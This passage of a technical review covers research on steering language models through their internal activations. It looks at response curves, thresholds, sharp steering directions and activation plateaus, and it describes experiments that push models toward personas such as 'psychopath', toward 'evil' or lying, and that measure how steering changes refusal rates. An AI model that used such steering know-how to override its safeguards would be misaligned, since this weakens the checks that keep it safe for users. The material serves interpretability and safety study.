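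They found a bend in the curve rather than a jump, since performance climbed gradually after the onset. The softmax does not easily explain the flat stretch before the onset. At a probability of 25%, a logistic curve already has three-quarters of its maximum slope, so a steady gain in log-odds on every question would have raised the score immediately. Averaging over questions might explain the flat stretch. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) found that as models grew, results on hard questions first got worse and then better, while results on easy questions improved, declined and then improved steadily. The two trends cancelled out at first, keeping the overall score flat.

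Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, that a continuous measure is not enough to make performance predictable. They followed each step from the log-probability of the right answer to multiple-choice accuracy. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation between that log-probability and training compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. The share of questions above that level fell to 40% when they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the available options. Switching to the Brier score changed little, and the all-or-nothing accuracy score lowered the correlations further. Much of the loss thus came before any cut-off was applied, because the probabilities of the wrong options fluctuated with scale. In an intervention experiment,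 a bend in the log-odds between two answers may likewise come from a change in the competing answer's probability.

More recent evidence is mixed. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, who mixed synthetic biographies into web text and found sharp changes in how much models learned, both as the models grew and as the share of biographies rose. The changes also appeared in the loss, which is continuous. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed leaderboard results for thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition. Even with so many models, this is limited evidence against jumps, because pooling model families that jumped at different sizes would produce a smooth curve. A further complication is that training runs that differ only in their random seed can split into successes and failures (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025).

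In their November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations. Hong and Hong's work fits this view, as they chose continuous statistics for their Shakespeare experiment in reply to the 2023 critique. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

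### What a smooth measure leaves open

Rescaling the vertical axis can turn any continuous curve that always rises into a straight line. A measure that makes a jump disappear is therefore weak evidence that the internal change is smooth, unless there is an independent reason to prefer that measure. There is such a reason for the log-odds between two tokens, because they are close to a linear function of the final residual stream. If they change smoothly, the softmax and the decoding can account for a jump in the output. But they reflect only one direction in the final residual stream, and the model may change abruptly in others.

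A smooth measure can also fail to show an important change. Du, Zeng and colleagues discuss earlier work in which models became steadily better at predicting the text of correct options. For most of training, the models also became better at predicting the text of wrong options, and the two trends separated only near the end. The smooth curve for the correct options therefore did not show when the models began to tell right from wrong. Averages can hide abrupt changes too. If each of 1,000 prompts switches suddenly at a different steering strength, the average response is smooth. Plotting the prompts separately would reveal the switches.

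Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which many attention heads gradually learned to continue repeated sequences, and their combined effect produced a sharp change in the model's performance. The jump in performance was real, even though no single head changed abruptly. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) give priority to this kind of internal evidence in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They argue that an ability is emergent only if a simpler description of the model's internal workings explains it, which no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can establish.

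To someone using a model, the discrete outcome may matter more than the log-odds. A program either runs or fails, and one wrong token can make it fail. The apparent size of a change also depends on which discrete outcome is measured. When Du, Khan and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on a set of programming problems in both number formats, only 26% of the programs were identical token for token, but in 98% of cases both versions passed the tests or both failed.

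## Is the response to steering a threshold or a smooth curve?

In most experiments, the probability of a steered behaviour follows a smooth S-curve as the steering strength α rises. Researchers often speak of thresholds, but many of these are levels they chose to mark on the curve. A simple theory explains why the curve is S-shaped and what limits its steepness, and tests on real models show where the response departs from this shape.

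### Why a steered concept follows an S-curve

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a model simple enough to solve exactly. They divide the vocabulary into groups of tokens, one for each concept, and let each prompt contain tokens from only one group. A token is more likely after prompts of its own concept than after other prompts. The model stores one vector for each prompt and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. It has no layers, and its predictions match the training data perfectly. The steering vector v is the usual difference of means.

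Since the logits are linear in the stored vector, adding αv to it adds αM(z) to the logit of each token z, apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens. M(z) is the token's average log-probability after prompts that express the concept, minus its average after the contrasting prompts. Steering therefore multiplies each token's original probability p(z) by an exponential factor and rescales the results to sum to 1:

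p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ_y p(y) exp(αM(y))

M is positive for tokens of the target concept and negative for all others.

This formula explains why most tokens' probabilities rise and then fall. Differentiating its logarithm gives

d log p_α(z) / dα = M(z) − M̄(α)

where M̄(α) is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its own M is above this average. But steering keeps shifting probability towards tokens with high M, which raises the average until it overtakes every token except those with the highest M. Tokens outside the concept have lower M, so they peak at smaller α than tokens inside it.

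Suppose the concept is joy and has two tokens, "happy" with M = 1 and "joyful" with M = 2, while all other tokens have M = −1. If "happy" starts at 5% and "joyful" at 0.1%, the formula gives:

| α | "happy" | "joyful" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 28% | 1.5% | 29% |
| 2 | 67% | 10% | 77% |
| 4 | 48% | 52% | 99.7% |
| 6 | 11% | 89% | over 99.9% |

The probability of "happy" peaks at about 73% near α = 2.5 and then falls as "joyful" replaces it. Tracking only "happy" would make steering appear to succeed and then fail, even though the concept as a whole becomes steadily more likely.

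The combined probability follows an S-curve because the log-odds of the concept against everything else always rise with α. Their slope is the average M inside the concept, which is positive, minus the average M outside it, which is negative. In the example, the slope grows from 2.02 at α = 0 towards 3. It can never exceed the difference between the highest and lowest M of any token, so α must increase by at least 4.39 divided by that difference for the probability to rise from 10% to 90%. The curve can be steep, but it has no threshold at which the response changes form.

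The same model shows why steering in either direction harms general performance. Its predictions already match the data, so any change to them increases the loss. For small α, the increase is α²/2 times the variance of M across tokens, averaged over prompts. Doubling a small α therefore quadruples the increase. The increase is very small at first, but there is no threshold below which steering leaves the loss unchanged.

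### Tests on real models

Unlike the simplified model, a transformer normalises its activations. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this changes the effect of steering at very large strengths. As α grows, the added vector becomes much larger than the original activation, and after normalisation only the direction of v remains. The logits then approach fixed values that are the same for every prompt.

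They tested the theory on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, including models from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families. They steered towards 12 concepts, such as joy, lying and mathematics, and plotted the eight tokens that were most probable at α = 200. Most of these rose and then fell, and a few kept rising. The plots therefore show how steering affects the tokens it makes most probable, not the whole vocabulary.

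They also measured the loss on a million tokens of web text. In all the models, the loss rose as α moved away from 0 in either direction and levelled off at large steering strengths, as the theory predicts.

The evidence for the S-curve is weaker. The paper reports that the prediction held more often than not. Steering early layers produced erratic curves, and the curves were less consistent in Llama 2 than in other models and less clean for lying than for joy. At some steering strengths, the most probable token was a punctuation mark, and the output degenerated before the concept became common.

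The judge model caused another deviation. When they steered Gemma 3 1B towards "evil", the share of completions labelled evil rose, dipped and rose again, which could be misread as two thresholds. The first rise occurred largely because the judge mislabelled completions with words such as "cold" or "sad" as evil. Most of that rise disappeared after they added examples of such mistakes to the judge's instructions.

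By contrast, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that the expression of most traits peaked at low to moderate steering strengths and then declined, while the coherence of the answers fell steadily. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a judge that was instructed to count any word linked to the concept as a success, even in a sentence that made no sense.

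Discarding broken text causes a different problem, because the curve then describes only the outputs that remain. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026), researchers steered models that imitate individual people towards gratitude or a feeling of lacking control. Answers to a question that checked for the feeling changed steadily with steering strength. At the highest strength, however, only 72% of the gratitude outputs and 77% of the lack-of-control outputs were in a usable format, so the last points on the curves leave out the rest.

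### Equal steps in strength are unequal turns

Equal increases in α turn an activation less and less, as noted earlier, and a simple formula gives the size of each turn. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, works out the geometry for steering along the output vector of a single neuron, but it applies to any vector v that is perpendicular to the residual stream r. Let g be the length of the added vector relative to the residual stream:

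g = α‖v‖ / ‖r‖

The sum r + αv is then the long side of a right triangle whose other sides have lengths ‖r‖ and g‖r‖, so its length is ‖r‖√(1 + g²). The alignment of the sum with v, meaning the cosine of the angle between them, is the side along v divided by the long side:

alignment = g / √(1 + g²)

Raising g from 0 to 0.5 increases the alignment from 0 to 0.45, but raising it from 2 to 2.5 adds only 0.03. At small g the alignment nearly equals g, so equal increases in g have almost equal effects. The alignment is 4% below g at g = 0.3 and 29% below at g = 1.

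Liu measured the alignment at a range of strengths in six model architectures, and it matched the formula to two decimal places. Since the formula is plain trigonometry, this mainly confirms that the neurons' output vectors start out almost perpendicular to the residual stream. For a vector that starts at an alignment of c₀ instead of zero, the formula becomes

alignment = (c₀ + g) / √(1 + 2c₀g + g²)

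If c₀ is strongly negative, this curve is S-shaped. With c₀ = −0.9, the alignment changes slowly at first, then 12 times as fast as at the start when g reaches 0.9, and then slowly again. Steering against a direction that already dominates the activation could therefore look like crossing a threshold even if later layers responded in proportion to the alignment. This should be rare for ordinary steering vectors, because two directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

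Some behaviours switch sharply along this scale. Liu found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that makes the model multiply when asked to add. The model kept adding until the alignment reached about 0.3 (g ≈ 0.31), then switched to multiplying. Its output broke down near 0.84 (g ≈ 1.55). A neuron in Qwen3-4B that turns English output into Chinese also took effect at about 0.3. At about 0.6, a third neuron, in Qwen3.5-2B, made the model call simple sums "mathematically impossible".

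Liu describes these switches as crossing the boundary of a basin, a region of states that later computation draws together. The measurements don't establish this, because Liu scored the arithmetic answers by exact match, which would make a smooth shift in log-odds from the sum to the product look just as abrupt. The log-odds would show whether the model's preference changes sharply at 0.3 or at a steady rate.

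### Steering and examples add up in log-odds

Bigelow and colleagues did measure the probabilities directly. They combined steering with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a behaviour from examples in its prompt. Their formula for the log-odds that the model shows the behaviour has three terms:

log-odds = aα + b + γN^c

The first term is the effect of steering, and a sets how strong the vector's effect is. The second, b, is the log-odds without steering or examples. The third is the effect of N examples, where γ sets its size and c is an exponent below 1, so each example adds less than the one before. The paper interprets the formula as Bayesian updating, in which b is the model's prior belief, the examples are evidence, and steering changes the prior. The steering term rests on the assumption that the model represents the concept as a direction in activation space and that the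 log-odds depend linearly on how far an activation extends along that direction.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered questions about whether it would say things such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want". The prompt included examples of similar questions, answered as a particular persona would answer them. The five personas included a psychopath, a narcissist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The answer that matched the persona was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, which separates adopting the persona from simply saying "yes" more often.

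They used 29 steering strengths and 25 example counts ranging from 0 to 128. For each of the 725 combinations, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 randomly drawn prompts. They fitted a, b, γ and c for each persona. To test the fit, they repeatedly left out a few neighbouring steering strengths and predicted the results there from the rest. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas.

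The formula also predicts the crossover, the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes more likely than the alternative. This is where the log-odds equal zero:

N* = (−(aα + b) / γ)^(1/c)

Predicted and measured crossovers had a correlation of 0.97. Other models gave similar results. The correlation for probabilities was 0.98 in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. The correlation for crossovers was 0.91 in Qwen and 0.97 in Gemma. For traits that Llama-3.1-8B already tended to show, the correlation for probabilities was lower, at 0.87.

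### Why the "phases" are not phases in the physical sense

Bigelow and colleagues plot the probability of the persona's answer against steering strength and number of examples. They divide the plot into two regions, which they call phases, according to whether that answer is more or less likely. They stress that behaviour can change suddenly and dramatically near the boundary. In their formula, however, the change is smooth, and adding examples does not make it sharper as steering strength varies.

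With N fixed, the log-odds are a straight line in α with slope a. The probability is then a logistic curve, whose midpoint is at

α* = −(b + γN^c) / a

and whose rise from 10% to 90% has a width of 4.39/a. N appears in the midpoint but not in the width. For example, take a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and c = 0.5. The midpoint is at α = 3 with no examples, at 2 with four examples, at 1 with 16 and at 0 with 36. The width is 2.2 every time.

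In the two-state system described earlier, the size N multiplied the intervention strength, so the curve became steeper as N grew. Here N is in a separate term added to the steering term, so it only moves the curve sideways. If the formula held for any number of examples, adding more would keep moving the midpoint towards negative α, but the curve would never approach a step. The boundary on the plot is the line where the two answers are equally likely. Near it, a unit of steering strength changes the probability by at most a/4, or 50 percentage points in the example, and the log-odds change at the same rate there as elsewhere.

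The correlation of 0.98 across the whole plot shows that the formula puts high and low probabilities in the right places. It is a less sensitive test of the slope, because many of the 725 points lie on plateaus where the probability is close to its limit. Fitting a separate slope for each number of examples would test the formula's prediction about the slope directly. The formula also describes averages over 100 prompts, and Bigelow and colleagues note that it fits averages better than the raw data.

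The straight-line relation holds only over a limited range. The predicted S-curve appeared at strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. At larger strengths, up to ±10, the probability of the persona's answer moved towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. The limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived could account for this. If strong steering makes the output the same for every prompt, the model gives "yes" the same probability on every question. Half of the persona's answers are "yes", so the probability of the persona's answer would average 50%.

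### Small components with large effects

The additive formula treats a steering vector as a single direction with a single slope. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, broke steering vectors into components and found that a small part of a vector can have a disproportionate effect. They started from a loss that measures how unlikely the model is to begin its answer with a chosen target token, such as "Great" for positive sentiment:

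L(v) = −log p(target token)

Azizi and colleagues averaged this loss over 12 prompts and estimated the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the steering vector, which they call the steering Hessian. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue measures how strongly the loss curves along it. The 15 directions with the strongest curvature are the "sharp" directions. They computed these for 36 conditions, covering four behaviours and three layers in each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

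Curvature varied greatly between directions. In each condition, the largest eigenvalue found was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest. The steering vectors lay mostly outside the sharp directions, which accounted for 1% to 5% of their squared length. Removing this part barely changed a vector's direction, and its cosine with the original stayed above 0.974.

Removing the sharp part of the steering vector clearly changed the generated text. At one layer of Mistral, a sentiment score that runs from −1 to 1 rose from 0.67 with the full vector to 0.97 without the sharp part. Removal also raised the honesty score by 0.01 to 0.09 in all ten tests of whether models correct a misconception instead of agreeing with it. When Azizi and colleagues rescaled the sharp part to full length and steered with it alone, honesty fell in all ten tests and sentiment moved the wrong way in all nine sentiment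 tests.

Their main result, that sharp directions reverse the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions, is weaker than it sounds. They counted an input as reversed if the target token was less likely than an opposing token after steering. An input can meet this criterion even if steering had no effect, or had the intended effect but too weakly. By the same measure, random directions reversed 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions. Sharp directions did barely better for sentiment, at 60% to 88%. Only some of their rates are clearly higher than those for random directions, such as 99% to 100% for agreement with misconceptions in Llama.

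A model can be very sensitive to steering in some direction without having a phase boundary along it. Sensitivity is how much the output changes per unit of movement, and a boundary is a place along the path where the response differs from the response on either side. If the log-odds of the target token against the alternatives equal ks, where s is the steering strength and k is a large constant, they change quickly at every value of s, so no value marks a boundary.

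Large curvature does not indicate a boundary either. For the same straight line in log-odds, the second derivative of the loss is

d²L/ds² = k² p(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the target token. With k = 20, the curvature is 100 at p = 0.5 and only 4 at p = 0.01. The peak at p = 0.5 comes entirely from the softmax. A direction with ten times the slope has a hundred times the curvature at the same probability, so large eigenvalue ratios are compatible with log-odds that are perfectly straight in every direction. The steering Hessian is also a measurement at a single strength. To find a boundary, a researcher would have to move along a sharp direction in small steps and see whether the log-odds bend.

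Two nearly identical steering vectors can have different effects, so noise in the examples used to compute a vector may shift the apparent threshold in the response curve.

### Marked levels and real thresholds

Some published thresholds are defined by a level that researchers chose. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) steers with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate components. It defines each feature's threshold as the strength at which the model's refusal rate has risen by 10 percentage points. Every curve that rises far enough has such a point, even if it is smooth. Suppose the refusal rate starts at 5% and its log-odds rise by 1 for each unit of strength. The rate has then risen by 5 points at a strength of 0.75, by 10 points at 1.2 and by 20 points at 1.85. The threshold varies by a factor of 2.5 depending on the level chosen, although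 the curve doesn't change abruptly at any of these strengths. The measure is still useful for comparing features if the level stays the same.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also singles out one steering strength, at which a judge gives the model's first attempts at an answer an average score of 30 out of 100. This strength varied greatly from feature to feature. The individual scores fell into two groups, because most answers either stayed largely on topic or derailed completely, so few answers scored near 30. The average mainly reflects the share of answers that derailed, which can change smoothly with strength even though most answers clearly belong to one group or the other.

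Scores that fall into two groups could come from two stable internal states, but they would also appear if an early token committed the model to one kind of answer. The scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Each prompt has its own threshold

The additive formula may explain why one steering strength rarely suits all prompts. If the log-odds of the intended answer start at B for a prompt and rise by a for each unit of strength, the preferred answer changes at strength α = −B/a. With a = 2, this happens at a strength of 1 for a prompt that starts at −2, and at 4 for a prompt that starts at −8. If a is negative, stronger steering makes the intended answer less likely.

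Braun and colleagues found many such prompts in Llama 2 and looked for the cause in the pairs of contrasting texts used to compute each steering vector. The vector is the average of the activation differences between the two texts in each pair. Steering had larger effects and moved fewer samples the wrong way when these differences pointed in similar directions. The average of scattered differences was a poor guide for any single prompt. Vectors computed for the same behaviour from differently formatted training prompts had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, although their average effects were similar.

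Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 datasets. They measured the ratio of the squared distance between the average activations of the two groups of texts to the variation inside each group. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with the effect of steering and accounted for a little over half of its variance. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio was high when the computed vector lay close to that direction. This supports the view that steering often fails because the vector is a poor estimate of the concept's direction, though the evidence from real models is only correlational.

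They measure the effect by fitting a straight line to the average logit difference at several steering strengths and taking its slope. This is a sensible way to compare behaviours, but it cannot distinguish a threshold from a gradual rise, because both can give the same slope.

The threshold also depends on whether the model is used in ordinary chat or as an agent, which uses tools over several turns. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured full response curves for steering in both settings. Qwen2.5-7B reached half of its maximum response at a strength of 33.0 in chat and 20.6 as an agent. In Llama-3.1-8B the order was reversed, with 4.8 in chat and 5.9 as an agent. Comparing the settings at only one strength can therefore mislead. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering had ten times as much effect on the agent as in chat at one strength, and 0.84 times as much at another.

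If the agent setting only added a constant to the log-odds, as examples do in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, it would move the curve sideways without changing its shape. Pinto found that a sideways shift fitted the data better than a change in height in all five cases tested, but the shape also changed in three of them. Pinto also tried five S-curve formulas. The one chosen in advance fitted best in only one case, and the estimated size of the shift varied up to threefold with the formula, although its direction stayed the same. So even a good S-curve fit is weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

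The more widely the thresholds of individual prompts are spread, the less an average curve shows about how sharply each prompt responds. Suppose every prompt follows a logistic curve with a slope of 10 in log-odds per unit of steering strength, so that each rises from 10% to 90% over 0.44 units. If the prompts' midpoints are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the average curve takes about 2.6 units to make the same rise, six times as many. It would be almost as wide if every prompt jumped instantly, so the smooth averages in most steering experiments cannot rule out abrupt changes in individual prompts.

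## Why do activations show flat regions with sharp edges?

When researchers follow one prompt at a time, they see abrupt changes in the activations themselves, before any softmax, decoding rule or judge could sharpen them. A typical activation sits on an activation plateau, a range of perturbations over which activations in later layers change little. A plateau boundary is the narrow range between two plateaus where those later activations change quickly. The most likely explanation is that trained MLP blocks each stretch the space near a boundary by a small factor, and these factors multiply over many layers.

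### The prediction behind the discovery

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, looked for plateaus because a theory predicted them. Many researchers think that language models represent concepts, or features, as directions in activation space, and that models fit in more features than the space has dimensions, which is called superposition. These directions cannot all be perpendicular, so each active feature also adds a little noise to the others. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) analyses how a network could compute with features stored this way, and includes a circuit that corrects the resulting errors. If GPT-2 contains something similar, it should also suppress small changes that an experimenter makes to its activations.

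To test this, Heimersheim and Mendel took ten-token passages of web text and rotated the last token's activation after the first layer of GPT-2 small towards random directions, keeping its length constant. They measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the rotation. The divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. As a control, they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and the divergence rose immediately.

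In their explanation, a real activation contains about 100 active features out of perhaps 20,000. A random perturbation spreads thinly over many features, and the model corrects each small error. They also warned that the experiment might only show that GPT-2 behaves oddly on activations it never normally produces.

The theory made a second prediction. A step towards another real activation concentrates the change in fewer features, so it should overcome the correction sooner than a step towards a random point. The first results agreed, but Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison. A step from x towards a target x′ gives

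x + s(x′ − x) = (1 − s)x + sx′

which removes part of the original activation as well as adding something new. Lee and Heimersheim instead added the difference between two unrelated activations, which leaves the original in place. Over about 2 million tokens, these steps changed the predictions less on average. Differences between real activations now had almost the same effect as differences between artificial ones. Heimersheim later added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in the second result.

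The new baseline also removed an apparent anomaly. In an earlier experiment, replacing GPT-2's activations with a sparse autoencoder's imperfect reconstructions disturbed the model's predictions much more than random changes of the same size did, which suggested a fault in the autoencoders. But those random changes, unlike real activations, were spread equally in all directions. Compared with the new baseline, the reconstruction errors no longer looked unusually harmful, although the match varied between layers. Under the new baseline, Lee and Heimersheim's curves still showed plateaus, with the divergence staying low at first and then rising in a roughly straight line.

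### Curves for a thousand pairs of prompts

Janiak and colleagues used paths between two prompts, as in the house example, instead of random directions. Their larger test used 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. In both families, the median curve was sharper for larger models. The median of each pair's steepest slope, which does not depend on where along the path the pair jumps, was also higher for larger models.

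Model size and depth are partly confounded in this comparison. OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMo-1B has 16, so the extra layers could account for some of the sharpening. The two larger Qwen2 models both have 28 layers, so any difference between them must come from something else, such as width or training.

The shape of the curves also depended on training. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. Across versions of OLMo saved during training, the curves sharpened as the models processed more text, and the smaller model stopped sharpening earlier. Janiak and colleagues also mapped a two-dimensional slice through three activations of OLMo-7B, colouring each point by how closely the model's output matched its output for each of the three. At first the colours blended smoothly. As training went on, they separated into solid patches with ever narrower borders, and in some slices a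 patch seemed to split in two.

Janiak and colleagues interpret the nearly straight curves for similar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B as a sign that these prompts share a plateau. In the larger Qwen2 models, the curves for similar and dissimilar prompts differed less. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

A single neuron switching on or off does not explain the jumps. Each MLP block in Qwen2 contains gates, which are numbers that control how much each neuron contributes. Hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign between one prompt and the other, while the output crossed only one visible boundary.

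Janiak and colleagues mention similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models. They say Gemma is an exception but give no data for it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and in five models from other families. They rotated activations towards chosen directions instead of blending two prompts, so the results need not conflict.

### Where in the network plateaus form

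Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the effect through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token, and rotated the last token's activation from one prompt's value to the other's while its length changed evenly. At a later layer they measured

r = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

where x is the activation at that layer, and A and B are the activations there for the two original prompts. This relative distance runs from 0 at A to 1 at B.

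When they intervened early and measured at successively later layers, the plateaus became flatter and the boundary sharper with each layer. When they measured at the last layer and intervened later, the boundary became more gradual. They then moved both the intervention and the measurement through the network, keeping the number of layers between them fixed. The boundary was sharper when there were more layers in between, and early layers sharpened it more than late ones. Janiak and colleagues had seen a hint of this in Qwen2-1.5B, where interventions after the seventh layer gave smoother curves than interventions after the first, though still with a clear jump.

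To find out whether the attention blocks or the MLP blocks produce the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze one type at a time. At every layer, they replaced the attention block's output with its average over all the steps of the path, so that it could no longer respond to the intervention. The curves hardly changed. When they did the same to the MLP blocks, the plateaus disappeared. The MLP blocks are therefore necessary for plateaus in this experiment, and nearly sufficient.

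Attention could in principle produce plateaus as well, because the softmax gives a position almost no weight while its score is far below the others and almost all the weight once its score is far above them. But this design limits attention's effect, because only the last token's activation varies and the vectors at every earlier position stay the same. Steering at all positions changes those vectors too, so attention might matter more there. Finlayson and colleagues also attribute the effect mainly to the MLP blocks. In several experiments, they removed all context except a start-of-text marker and still found similar regions around activations.

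Normalisation could also produce this pattern. On a straight path between activations of similar length, the vector is shortest and turns fastest in the middle, so the input to a layer that receives only the vector's direction would change fastest there. Rotating the activation avoids this at the first step, but the vectors can still become shorter in later layers.

Shinkle and Heimersheim therefore repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large that Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) had trained to work without LayerNorm in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. LayerNorm, the normalisation GPT-2 uses, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Baroni and colleagues replaced the standard deviation with a constant in one normalisation step after another, training the model a little further after each replacement. The final loss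 on web text was 2.638, compared with 2.624 for a model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm.

The curves without LayerNorm were almost identical to the originals, so plateaus do not require it. LayerNorm may still contribute in the ordinary model, where Shinkle and Heimersheim found that activations become shorter near the boundary, which makes LayerNorm more sensitive there. The modified model also started from weights trained with LayerNorm, and a model that never had it might behave differently.

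Finally, they measured each MLP block's sensitivity at each step along the path. They computed the block's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and took the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This sensitivity peaked at the plateau boundary. The peak was narrower in deeper layers, as one would expect if earlier layers had already moved most points away from the boundary. Neurons also crossed zero more often there, but only moderately. These measurements describe example prompt pairs in one model, and the Jacobian norm includes directions in which the activation never moves. Still, both these measurements and the freezing experiment locate the effect in many MLP blocks.

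### How gentle layers make a steep boundary

A simple function shows how this can happen without a threshold in any layer. Let x be the position between two activations, with 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and suppose each layer changes it by the rule

x → 3x² − 2x³

The rule leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged. Its slope is 6x(1 − x), which is 0 at both ends and 1.5 at the midpoint. One layer that applies this rule gives a gentle S-curve.

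By the chain rule, the slope of several layers together is the product of their separate slopes. The midpoint stays at 0.5 in every layer, so the slope there is 1.5 after one layer, 1.5² after two, and 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7 after ten:

| Number of layers | Slope at the midpoint | Share of the path in which the output rises from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 61% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 30% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 13% |
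| 10 | 57.7 | 1.8% |

The plateaus form at the same time. A point that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.35, 0.28 and 0.20 in the first three layers, and after seven layers it falls below 0.0001. A point that starts at 0.6 approaches 1 just as fast. With ten layers, none of 50 evenly spaced blends would give an output between 10% and 90%, so the curve would look like a jump.

The rule also fits the way a transformer adds an update to the residual stream. It is the same as adding

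−x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)

to x. This update pushes x down when it is below 0.5 and up when it is above. Its size never exceeds 0.096, less than a tenth of the distance between the two ends. Ten small corrections are enough to produce a steep boundary.

After ten layers the output is still a polynomial in x, so it has no jump. Every starting value below 0.5 would end at 0, and every one above it at 1, only if the layers repeated the same rule forever. A forward pass has finitely many layers, so it never reaches that limit. A steep boundary at the end of the network is therefore not evidence that some layer contains a threshold or that the model has separate long-run states.

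The measurements in GPT-2 Large favour this gradual account. Shinkle and Heimersheim saw the boundary sharpen layer by layer, and plateaus formed even when they intervened late in the network. A threshold in one layer should instead make the curves turn sharp at that layer and stay about equally sharp afterwards.

In real models, each layer could stretch the middle of the path much less than in the example. If each of the 23 layers after the first in Qwen2-0.5B stretched it by only 10%, the total stretch would be a factor of 1.1²³, or about nine. Each further layer in the example eventually shrinks the width of the rise near the boundary by a third, whereas in the two-state system the width shrank in proportion to 1/N, where N is the system's size.

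Depth produces a sharp edge only if the steep parts of the layers line up. If the second layer were steepest away from the point where the first layer sends the midpoint, large slopes would multiply small ones and the boundary would spread out. Janiak and colleagues found nearly straight curves in untrained models, which have the same number of layers and the same nonlinear functions as trained ones. Training must therefore shape the layers so that they stretch the path in matching places.

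Well before anyone looked for plateaus in language models, *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016) measured how a network's output changes as its input moves along a one-dimensional path. It found that the complexity of the function can grow exponentially with depth. This growth alone doesn't create plateaus, since a network could stretch every part of the path equally.

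Finlayson and colleagues provide further evidence from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They moved around a circle through two activations and measured the speed of the output of a block of several layers, meaning how far it moved per unit of rotation. Between two real activations, the speed rose to a peak, which they call a velocity barrier. Between two artificial activations, made to match some of the statistics of real ones, there was typically no barrier. A randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair 94% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of artificial activation.

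When Finlayson and colleagues examined single layers, the speed profiles of real and artificial activations did not differ significantly. This is consistent with an effect that builds up over several layers. But they also examined the surroundings of one activation rather than a path between two, so the number of layers was not the only difference.

### Do relative distances exaggerate the flatness?

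Janiak and colleagues divide the output's distance from its starting point by that distance at the end of the path. For one pair of prompts this only rescales the vertical axis, but it can mislead a reader who compares pairs, because a curve can look flatter even where the model is more sensitive. Suppose the outputs for two unlike prompts are 100 units apart, and those for two similar prompts are 10 apart. If the first pair's output covers 5% of its range in the first third of the path, the curve looks flat, though the output has moved 5 units. If the second pair's output moves at a constant rate, the curve looks like a steady slope, but the output moves only 3.3 units in the same third.

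The ratio r that Shinkle and Heimersheim use has a different weakness. It is 0.5 for every point equally far from A and B, so a flat stretch near 0.5 could hide a large movement away from both. A flat stretch near 0 or 1 is still good evidence of a plateau. Near A, for example, r is roughly the distance from A divided by the distance between A and B, so a value close to 0 means that the output has stayed close to A on that scale. The ratio also adds no sharpness of its own when the output moves straight from A to B, because r then equals the fraction of the distance covered.

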